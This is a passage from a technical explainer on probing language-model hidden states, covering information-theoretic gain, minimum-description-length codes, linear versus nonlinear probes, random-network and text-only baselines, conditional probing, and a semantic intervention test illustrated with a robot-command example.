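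gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here *c*(*R*) is the replacement vector. The experimenter trains one probe on the hidden states and another on the replacements, then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's to get the gain. For an ambiguous word such as "love", the gain measures how much the hidden state helps determine the tag beyond what the word itself provides.

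"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimated how much more information about linguistic labels a probe can extract from multilingual BERT, an early transformer, than from fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors. It covered eleven languages and used the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.39, so the gain from BERT was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which depend more on the rest of the sentence, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12%.

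A true gain can't be negative, because *c*(*R*) contains nothing that isn't in *R*, but the estimate for Turkish tags was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had limited training data and came closer to the ideal on fastText than on BERT.

A second control in the same experiment gave each word its own arbitrary vector, which the probe adjusted during training. In principle, these vectors identify a word as well as fastText does, so they carry the same information about its tag. Yet in Turkish they left 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText. The 0.65-bit difference must come from how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector. Even with large, carefully tuned probes, then, the experiment measured ease of extraction to a considerable extent. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much information the sentence adds about a word's tag,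 which is a fact about Turkish rather than BERT.

### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a numerical measure of ease of extraction. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Her message can be short if the labels follow from the hidden states by a simple rule, but it must be much longer if the relation is arbitrary. Its length depends on how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to reach that quality.

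The online code measures that effort through the amount of training data. Alice sends the labels in blocks. She and Bob have no probe for the first block, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain after every block. For blocks ending at labels *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, the total is:

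L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), for *i* = 1 to S − 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe assigns after training on the first *t*ᵢ labels. Encoding a label takes −log₂ of the probability the probe gave it, so a label given a probability of one half takes 1 bit.

Suppose an experimenter has 800 robot headings and two models. One model stores the heading in an easily read form, and the other stores only the commands. The losses below are invented for illustration.

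| Labels sent | Training labels | Bits per label, heading stored | Bits per label, commands stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total bits | | 200 + 100 + 80 + 40 = 420 | 200 + 180 + 280 + 280 = 940 |

Without any probe, the message would take 1,600 bits. If both probes reach 98% accuracy after training on all 800 labels, the models are indistinguishable by accuracy, but one codelength is more than twice the other. The extra 520 bits in the longer code reflect how long its probe took to learn to execute the commands.

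#### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo with an MLP-2 probe and the same kind of random tags. ELMo's layer 0 holds word vectors that don't depend on the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

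On layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten probe sizes tested, while their code was longer with all ten. Codelength also distinguished layers 1 and 2, whose accuracies were so close that the random seed determined which was higher.

On layer 0, a probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones. The layer identifies the word, which is enough to determine its random tag, but contains no information about the rest of the sentence, which an ambiguous word's real tag depends on. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong here, which is a little unfair, because the random tags are more predictable from this layer. Codelength also takes into account that a probe needs much more data to learn them.

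They also tried a variational code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that don't help enough to offset the length they add. A probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags on layer 1, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had made their probes smaller by hand, whereas the variational code sets the size during training. The two codes rank the tasks the same way.

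Codelength still depends on the probe. Across the ten probe sizes on layer 1, it varied only from 87 to 96 thousand bits for the real tags, but from 477 to 790 thousand for the random tags, where narrower probes gave longer codes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit penalty for complexity. An experimenter can compare two codelengths obtained with the same probe, optimizer and block sizes, but there is no threshold above which a single codelength shows that the probe learned the task itself instead of extracting what the model encodes.

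### Two reasons for a low loss

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task, a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by splitting the probe's cross-entropy into three terms:

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

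KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the true probabilities *p* of the labels given the hidden state. H(*T*) is fixed by the data, so a low loss can come from an informative hidden state or from a probe that has learned its task well. If the robot probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the hidden state may carry all 2 bits about the heading, of which the probe reads 1.5, or it may carry only 1.5 bits, which the probe reads perfectly. We can't tell these cases apart from the loss, because we can't compute the KL term directly.

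This supports Hewitt and Liang, but in a narrower sense than their argument needs. The KL term measures how well the probe reads the hidden state, but not how much computation that takes. The mutual information can be 2 bits and the KL term zero both for a probe that executes a stored transcript and for one that reads a stored heading.

Zhu and Rudzicz then apply the formula to the two baselines. When selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of mutual information is the KL term on the real task minus the KL term on the control, plus a constant. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' gain has the same form. Both methods therefore work best when the probe fits the real and control data about equally well, and Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two methods are equivalent.

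Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states and that the replacement vectors are independent of the true labels. Neither assumption holds for the original methods. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which a probe can recover from the hidden state, and Pimentel and colleagues' replacement vectors contain most of the information about a word's tag.

The experiments are also less conclusive than the paper suggests. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, which suggests that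 using accuracy instead of loss can change which probe looks best, so it makes sense to report both.

### When linear and nonlinear probes disagree

The choice of probe often makes little difference. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared a linear probe with an MLP at 19 layers of four audio-language models, and the MLP's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it. Some recent studies have found larger differences, with varying causes.

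#### A label in the wrong form

A linear probe may fail where a nonlinear one succeeds because the experimenter defined the property in an awkward form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers needed nonlinear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, so one could object that the model had no real representation of the board. Later researchers asked instead whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes succeeded.

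The two labels differ by one step of computation. A piece that belongs to the current player is black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe can't combine ownership with turn to get colour, for the same reason that it can't add up the robot's turns, but an MLP can. The nonlinear probe's results correctly indicated that the model tracked the board, but the probe had probably computed the colours itself.

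Earlier probing also strongly underestimated how precisely models represent numbers, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025). The models' number embeddings follow wave-like patterns, and a probe built around these patterns recovered the numbers almost perfectly in most of the models tested, with OLMo 2 32B as an exception. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe for the result of a calculation did poorly, while MLP and logistic probes reached about 92% and a circular probe about 85%. A logistic probe normally scores each answer with a weighted sum too, so its success suggests that the linear probe did poorly more because of the form of its output than because it lacked power.

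#### More room for lookup

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for each word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its inflection, such as past tense. MLP probes predicted dictionary forms slightly more accurately than linear probes but were less selective, which the paper attributes partly to memorization.

However, the selectivity scores for dictionary forms are hard to interpret. They were close to zero for both kinds of probe, as expected when the real task is itself largely a lookup from word to label. The inflection results are more informative. Linear probes were about 90% accurate or better at most depths in every language except Turkish, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6, so an MLP had little room to improve on them.

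#### A stronger probe that does worse

An MLP can reproduce almost anything a linear probe does, but training may not find that solution. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. On Hinglish prompts, the linear probe for the Mistral model had an AUC of 0.893 and the MLP only 0.699. The linear probe's result shows that the information was available, so the MLP must have fitted its training data badly. In most other conditions, the two probes' AUCs differed by no more than about 0.01.

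Li and colleagues' prompting method beat the MLP probe on trained GPT-2 but lost to it on a copy with random weights, both in labelling phrases and in tagging parts of speech. A method that was simply weaker or stronger would have lost or won on both models. Probe power therefore isn't a single scale, and the number of layers or parameters is only a rough guide to what a probe can do.

#### Cases that remain open

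*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B with a high reasoning setting, an MLP had an AUC of 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64, which suggests a nonlinear signal. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the MLP's performance fell more than the linear probe's.

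In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested an MLP probe on ten cases in which the logit lens had failed to find the correct answer in any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an earlier hidden state, without training a probe. The MLP probe found the answer in five of the cases, and Nadaf concludes that the information was nonlinearly encoded there. It could also have been encoded linearly, along directions that the output step doesn't use, and ruling this out would require a trained linear probe. Nadaf also ran a control task, which exposed six false positives in a task about object colours, where the probes had exploited label frequencies.

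*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar inference from the gap between an MLP and the logit lens. It predicts that steering (adding a vector to the hidden states to change the output) is unlikely to work where the gap is large. Steering worked in all ten of Nadaf's cases, including the five where only the MLP could read the answer, so the gap is at best an uncertain predictor.

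#### Ways around the dispute

Capacity is also a problem when researchers intervene on the model. One method maps hidden states onto the variables of a proposed algorithm and tests whether swapping the variables' values has the predicted effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any model fits any algorithm perfectly if the maps can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In its experiments, nonlinear maps succeeded more than 80% of the time even on randomly initialized models.

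Mao and colleagues instead try to remove the correct answers from the probe's training. They continue training the language model with random rewards and measure how much it improves. Since the rewards don't depend on which answers are right, any improvement must come from what the model could already do or from the prompt. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 checkpoint improved from 13.5% to 57.0% in the best of 16 runs, with a mean gain of 13.7 points. The mean is the safer figure because picking the best run requires an answer key. The method also changes the model's weights, so it measures what the model can do after more training and doesn't locate a property in its hidden states.

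### Reporting a range of probes

No single probe size serves both sides of this dispute, but an experimenter can report a range of sizes and let the results show how much the conclusion depends on the choice:

1. Train a linear probe, MLP-1 probes with about 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 hidden units, and one MLP-2 probe on the same hidden states and data split.
2. Repeat each with several strengths of weight decay, including none, and several random seeds. Choose the settings on validation data that plays no part in the final score.
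3. Train each probe on subsets of increasing size. Voita and Titov roughly doubled theirs, from 0.1% of the data to all of it. Record held-out accuracy and cross-entropy at each size, and calculate the online codelength.
4. Run the same grid on a control task with suitable labels.
5. Report the whole grid and not only the best result.

Zhu and Rudzicz tested a range of probes on multilingual BERT. Without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units had better selectivity and gain than either larger or linear probes. A little weight decay helped, and stopping before 24,000 training steps could hurt.

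| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe does as well as any other and needs little data | The property is easy to extract | Whether the model's training made it easy |
| Real accuracy rises with probe size, but control accuracy stays low | The encoding is nonlinear, or the probe computes the property by a rule | Which of the two it is, and whether another form of the label would be linear |
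| Real and control accuracy rise together | Larger probes have more room to memorize | Whether they memorized the real labels |
| A larger probe does worse than the linear one | The larger probe fitted badly | Whether more data or weight decay would help |
| No probe does better than a simple baseline | The property may be absent at that layer | Other layers and positions, and larger training sets |

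For the robot, the second pattern is ambiguous, because either a heading stored in a nonlinear form or a bare list of commands could produce it. The two codelengths may differ, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance how long either should be.

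## Untrained networks and text-only classifiers as baselines

An experimenter can find out what a language model's training contributed to a probe's score by running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. The practice goes back to *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), which compared recurrent networks trained on translation, language modelling and two other tasks with networks that had random weights. Probes for grammatical labels did strikingly well on the random networks, but this effect disappeared when the probes had less labelled data to learn from.

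A probe on an untrained network probably relies on memorizing each word's usual tag. The network gives each word a distinctive but arbitrary vector, so the probe has to see a word in the labelled data before it can learn that word's tag. Training tends to give similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a probe on a trained network can apply what it learned about "dog" to "cat". This advantage matters much less once the labelled data cover nearly every word. The gap between the two networks can therefore be large or almost zero depending on the amount of labelled data, and it's safer to plot probe accuracy for both across several training-set sizes.

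### Building an untrained network

The experimenter keeps the architecture, tokenizer and texts, but replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers. She then extracts hidden states from the same layers and token positions and trains a new probe on them, because the directions the original probe learned don't carry over to another network. The new probe should also get its own search over settings such as weight decay, since settings chosen for the trained model could make the baseline look weaker than it is.

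Each layer of a random transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so the current token usually remains readable, and attention mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens. In the robot example, the hidden state would contain an imprecise record of the commands so far. The layers also apply nonlinear functions, and some of their outputs may happen to help a linear probe compute something it couldn't compute alone.

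The versions of the baseline differ in what they leave in place. In the table, "blocks" are the transformer's layers, without the input embeddings.

| What the experimenter randomizes | What stays the same | What the trained model's lead can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, drawn as at the start of training | Architecture, tokenizer and text | Anything that training changed |
| All weights, drawn with the trained weights' mean and variance | The same, plus the typical size of the weights | How training arranged the weights |
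| The blocks | The trained embeddings | What the blocks learned |
| One block | All the other weights | What that block contributes |
| Nothing, but she takes the weights from an early checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | What it learned afterwards |

Which weights to randomize depends on the claim being tested. Trained embeddings may already separate most nouns from most verbs, so a network with trained embeddings and random blocks is a demanding baseline for part-of-speech tagging. It suits the claim that the model works out a word's category from its context. For the broader claim that the model learned anything about parts of speech, all the weights should be random, because keeping the trained embeddings would subtract some of that learning.

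The size of the random weights matters too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models with networks using the models' published starting weights and with networks using random weights that matched the trained weights' mean and variance. On several measures, the matched networks were closer to the trained models. They suspect this is because the typical size of the weights changes a lot during training. They didn't measure probe accuracy, but the same change could partly explain why a probe does better on a trained model than on a freshly initialized one.

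An early checkpoint can be a strong baseline. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the hidden states of one of nine sentences in a prompt, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token to identify the altered sentence. In OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints, the probe was 98.3% accurate after 8.4 billion training tokens and 99.1% accurate on the released model. Before any training, accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

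Rubin and colleagues also ran a version without the question at the end of the prompt on three random networks. With a strong alteration, a probe at an unaltered token just after the list found the right sentence 31.5% of the time. After 256 more tokens, accuracy was 21.5%. Without an alteration, the figures were 11.5% and 10.9%, close to chance (one in nine). The architecture alone can evidently carry some information across hundreds of tokens.

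### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

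The paper's opening example uses BERT with every weight randomized. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Many of the main directions of variation in the hidden states correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. As in the salmon study, the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number, and they expect a correction to remove the correlations. That correction wouldn't help where a probe beats chance by a wide margin because the input itself contains the answer. In that case, the experimenter needs a different point of comparison.

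#### Testing against many random networks

The paper's proposed test treats the score of a random network as a quantity that varies from one draw of the weights to the next:

1. Train the probe on the real model and record its score.
2. Draw *B* random versions of the network.
3. Train a new probe on each version, using the same data and procedure, and record its score.
4. Count how many of the random versions score at least as high as the real model.

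The p-value is then:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real model, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with *B* random networks is 1/(*B* + 1), so it takes at least 20 to get *p* below 0.05, and with 100 the minimum is about 0.0099. The random networks don't need training, which reduces the compute required.

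An experimenter who tests every layer faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 12, giving about 0.0042. A test with 100 random networks cannot reach that level, and she would need at least 239. Alternatively, she can run a single test that compares the real network's best layer score with the best layer score from each random network.

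#### Three probing tasks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, each with 100 random networks.

For sentiment, the researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences and compared BERT with 100 fully randomized copies. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a large margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks, though BERT's lead tended to grow in later layers. At the 5% level, a non-significant result means that at least five of the random networks did as well as BERT. This doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, since a different dataset or a better way of combining the tokens might reveal a difference.

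For part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they outperformed guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information can already be read from the token embeddings and survives random layers. Such baselines vary in strength, however. In Li and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, a linear probe was less than half as accurate on a copy with random weights as on the trained model.

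The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The researchers randomized only the blocks and kept the trained embeddings. A linear probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing (a *Z* of 100). Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's last layers outperformed the 100 random networks, with a *Z* of about 25 relative to them.

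The spatial result shows why beating chance and beating a random network support different claims. Chance is the score a probe would get with no information about the input. Beating it shows that the place name reached the hidden state in a form the probe could use. Random networks also beat chance, reaching an R² of 0.38 without any trained blocks, so only the trained model's lead over 0.38 is evidence about those blocks.

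A *Z* of 25 also reflects how close together the random networks' scores were, so even a small lead would be many standard deviations wide. If their standard deviation were 0.004, for example, a *Z* of 25 would be a lead of 0.10. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings provide. To support this, the last layer has to beat the embeddings as well as the random networks, because random blocks make the embeddings harder to read. A last layer that only preserved the embeddings' R² of 0.45 would still beat the random networks' 0.38. The embeddings are also trained, so their 0.45 may partly reflect what the model learned about geography.

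### Random networks in two studies of sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for Pythia-1B. Ordinary probes on its hidden states were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for the same model before training. The tasks included identifying a text's language, a news article's topic and a person's profession from a short biography. The probes used hidden states averaged over the whole text. Individual words reveal much of the answer in such tasks, and averaging preserves information about which words occurred, so the untrained model's high score isn't surprising.

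The chance rate affects how much of the probe's success the random network can match. If half the texts in each task belong to the target class, chance is 50%, so the trained model scores 44 points above chance and the random network scores 34 above. If only a fifth do, always answering "no" gets 80%, so the trained model is 14 points above chance and the random network is 4 above. Experimenters should therefore report chance alongside the untrained baseline.

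*SAEBench* is mainly about sparse autoencoders, which are a different tool from probes. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. To score a feature's interpretability, researchers have a language model explain when the feature is active, then test how well a language model can use that explanation to recognize where the feature is active in other text.

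Heap and colleagues found that these interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random Pythia models, especially the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. The scores measure how easy the features are to explain, so similar scores don't imply that probes would be equally accurate on trained and random networks. A feature active only on the word "dog" is easy to explain, and a random network can easily produce one.

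They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. This number grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed at one or a few in the random networks. Karvonen and colleagues also found only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model than for the random one, but the trained model's autoencoders were much better at isolating labelled concepts.

### Classifiers that see only the text

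A text-only baseline predicts the label from the text without running the model being probed. The simplest kind uses one feature, such as the text's length or the token's position. A bag-of-words classifier uses word counts but ignores word order. A classifier trained on the average of the model's input embeddings also ignores order, but it can treat similar words alike. The strongest option is another language model trained to predict the label from the full text.

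The baseline classifier should be as expressive as the probe. The order of the robot's turns doesn't affect its heading, so a word-count classifier with a hidden layer could learn to predict the heading, but a linear one could not. An MLP probe on the hidden states might therefore outperform a linear classifier on word counts only because the probe has a hidden layer. The robot's position on the grid is harder to predict from word counts, since "move, turn right, move" and "turn right, move, move" have the same counts but lead to different squares.

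However, the strongest possible text classifier isn't always the best baseline. The text of a robot program fully determines the robot's heading, so a good enough text classifier would predict the heading perfectly and no probe could beat it, even if the model tracked the heading perfectly. A strong text classifier is more informative when the text should not determine the label.

#### Detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark

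*Excess Separability* examines probes for contamination, which try to separate test questions a model may have seen during training from questions it has not. Researchers have often used texts from before the model's training cutoff as the first group and later texts as the second. These groups also differ in topic and style, and earlier work found that a classifier with no access to the model could separate them well.

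The paper reviews an earlier probe that reached an AUC of 0.698 on groups split by date. The same method scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, with both groups drawn from the same dataset. The higher score may have come from differences between the texts. However, the contaminated models had seen the questions only once or twice, which might have left little to detect.

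*Excess Separability* therefore requires two controls. One is to repeat the whole analysis with random labels, drawn separately for each question, which can reveal a leak in the procedure. The other is the strongest classifier that the experimenter can build from the surface differences between the groups. The classifier combines four kinds of features:

- the average of the model's input embeddings
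- the frequencies of sequences of three to five characters
- simple statistics, such as length and the share of digits and punctuation
- the probabilities that a different language model, one that can't have memorized the questions, gives to the text.

The obvious next step is to subtract this classifier's accuracy from the probe's. The paper tested this subtraction on simulated hidden states with no contamination, where a sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

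| Features in the text classifier | Its balanced accuracy | False alarms after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The larger classifiers were less accurate because they had many more features but only the same few hundred questions to learn from. This made the probe look better by comparison, even though the language model had not changed. Adding features to a text baseline can therefore weaken it, so the experimenter should choose features by held-out accuracy.

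The paper solves this by comparing the layers with one another. It gives them weights that add up to zero, so the text classifier's accuracy cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read from one layer to the next, so the paper estimates this pattern from two groups of questions the model has not seen and subtracts it.

This correction was very noisy on deliberately contaminated models. Its results varied across random splits of the questions 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test had allowed for by chance. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value of the paper's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, which left no evidence of contamination in any of its tests. A comparison with a baseline has to include the baseline's own error, because the baseline is also an estimate.

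Better data can reduce the need for such corrections. *Excess Separability* requires the two groups to be so similar that someone who saw only the text could tell them apart no better than chance. The most reliable way to achieve this is to split a set of questions at random before training and include only one half in the training data. This is rarely possible with existing models, because the experimenter has to control the training.

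### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score also has a more basic flaw. Suppose that a probe on the hidden states and a classifier on the text both get 50%. The hidden states may contain the same information as the text features, or they may contain completely different information that happens to be worth the same amount. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring what the hidden state adds to the baseline:

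I_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*)

Here *T* is the label, *R* the hidden state, *B* the baseline features and V the family of probes. H_V is the lowest cross-entropy any probe in V can achieve, so the formula gives the reduction in uncertainty from adding the hidden state. In practice, the experimenter trains one probe on *B* joined to *R* and another on *B* joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the probes the same size. She then subtracts the first probe's held-out cross-entropy from the second's.

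Suppose the robot starts facing north and all four headings are equally common, so the uncertainty about its heading is 2 bits. The text features show only whether the number of turns so far is even or odd. If it is even, the robot faces north or south, and if it is odd, east or west, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Model A's hidden state also shows only whether the number is even or odd. Model B's hidden state shows whether the robot is facing either north or east, as opposed to south or west.

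| | Bits left, text features | Bits left, hidden state | Bits left, both | Lead of the hidden state | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Simple subtraction gives zero for both models. Conditional probing shows that model B's hidden state adds a full bit, because an odd number of turns and "north or east" together leave only east. A linear probe given both inputs would get every heading right.

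Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used word embeddings that ignore context as the baseline. They found that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. This fits the comparison of ELMo's two layers, where probes were slightly less accurate on the second layer, perhaps because word identity helped them less. A deep layer can lose some information about the word itself and still add a good deal about its role in the sentence.

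The same method could also help with probes for truthfulness and deception. On Gemma, the sycophancy probes described in the first section only narrowly beat a word-count classifier. This small lead could mean that the hidden states contain little beyond the choice of words. Alternatively, they could contain quite different information but lack some of what the word counts provide. Training a probe on the hidden states and word counts together would help distinguish these cases.

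As with Pimentel and colleagues' gain, estimates of conditional information can be negative even though the true value can't. This happens here because the joint probe has more inputs but the same amount of training data. The result also depends on the baseline and the family of probes. If *B* contains the starting heading and the number of turns in each direction, an MLP can compute the heading from *B* alone, so the conditional information is zero even if the model stores the heading perfectly. A linear probe can't compute the heading from the counts, so with linear probes the same hidden state would add information.

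### When the model stores the text well

A probe can pass all of these tests even if the model stores only a transcript of the text. Suppose an MLP probe for the robot's position on the grid is 90% accurate on the trained model, 60% on a random network and 55% on word counts. The trained model may have learned to track the robot, or it may have learned only to store the commands more clearly. Predicting the next command often depends on the order of the earlier ones, so training could well improve the model's record of that order. The record in a random network is less clear, and word counts omit the order entirely. The MLP could therefore be most accurate on the trained model because it can compute the robot's position from a clearer record of the commands.

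Conditional probing has the same weakness. If the baseline contains only word counts, a transcript of the commands adds their order, and a probe that can execute the commands will use that order to work out the robot's position. The conditional information would then be large even though the model had computed nothing about the position.

The experimenter could give the text classifier every command in order, with one slot for each, and the same MLP design as the probe. If the classifier matched the probe, she would have no evidence that the model tracks the robot. If the probe still did better, the model might have computed the position, or it might have stored the commands in a form that is easier to learn from. The effect of such a difference in form can be large. In Pimentel and colleagues' results for Turkish, two sets of vectors that both identified the word left very different amounts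 of uncertainty about its tag. To rule out this explanation, she needs a comparison in which both probes read the same hidden states.

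## Changing what the commands mean while keeping the text

A probe that executes a transcript of the commands has learned the robot's rules from its labels, and it could have learned different rules just as well. Jin and Rinard's semantic intervention baseline therefore trains two probes on the same hidden states, with each probe's labels based on a different meaning of the commands. If the hidden states record the commands unusually clearly, both probes benefit.

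### The syntactic record hypothesis

Under the syntactic record hypothesis, the model stores only the form of the text, though not necessarily a full transcript. For example, it might store only how many times each command had occurred. If it stored the number of right turns minus left turns, modulo 4, it would have the change in heading, not just a record of the text. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the name "syntactic transcript".

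A model can do its task well without keeping a full running state, so good performance doesn't rule out the hypothesis. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a model that performed strongly on programs made of variable assignments. At the best layer, linear probes recovered only 30.87% of the variables' values and 8.90% of complete program states. The paper suggests that the model tracks only the assignments relevant to its answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts about changes to the contents of boxes. If the model updated the contents one step at a time through its layers, probes should have found earlier states in earlier layers. They didn't, and the paper concludes that the model processes the changes in parallel. Neither result shows that the model keeps only a record, but both are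 reasons not to infer intermediate states from correct answers.

### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Run the model over the programs, record its hidden state at each command, and train a probe on the true program states.
2. Reassign the meanings of the commands.
3. Execute every program again under the new meanings, from the same starting state, and record the new state after each command.
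4. Train a new probe of the same design on the original hidden states, with the new states as labels.
5. Subtract the new probe's held-out accuracy from the original probe's. The difference is the gap.

In symbols, the new labels come from

*s*′ᵢ = exec_alt(tokenᵢ, *s*′ᵢ₋₁), with *s*′₀ = *s*₀

where *s*ᵢ is the program state after command *i*, the prime marks the new meanings, and exec_alt is the interpreter that applies them. Suppose "turn left" and "move" trade meanings. For a robot that starts out facing north, the program "turn right, move, turn left" originally gives the headings east, east, north. Under the new meanings it gives east, north, north. The experimenter pairs these new headings with the same three hidden states as before.

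In Jin and Rinard's experiment, the model writes the programs to solve a task, and many of them would fail under the new meanings. This doesn't matter, because the new meanings serve only to produce labels. The new probe is necessary because the original probe learned the old labels and would do badly on the new ones whatever the model stored.

If the hidden states contain only a record of the commands, the new probe should interpret it under the new meanings about as well as the original probe did under the old ones, so the gap between the two probes should be close to zero. If the hidden states contain the true heading, the new probe has to derive the new heading from the old one, which may be difficult or impossible.

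### Which meanings can change

Jin and Rinard set two requirements for the new meanings, both intended to keep the work of interpreting a record about the same.

The experimenter may only reassign operations that the language already has. She can make "turn right" mean "move", but not "jump three spaces diagonally". The jump might be harder for a probe to compute, and the probe's lower accuracy would then reflect the new operation rather than anything in the hidden states. The 2023 version states this restriction in terms of the language's grammar, allowing symbols to trade meanings only if they are alternatives in the same grammar rule. The robot's five commands all qualify because one rule lists them as the possible actions. The semicolon that joins two statements belongs to a different rule, so it can't trade meanings with "move".

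The new meanings must also preserve how commands combine. Each command must still act on the state left by the command before it in the text. "Turn right" can't mean a right turn at odd positions in the program and a left turn at even ones, because a probe would also have to keep track of positions. Random labels don't meet this requirement at all, because no execution of the program produces them.

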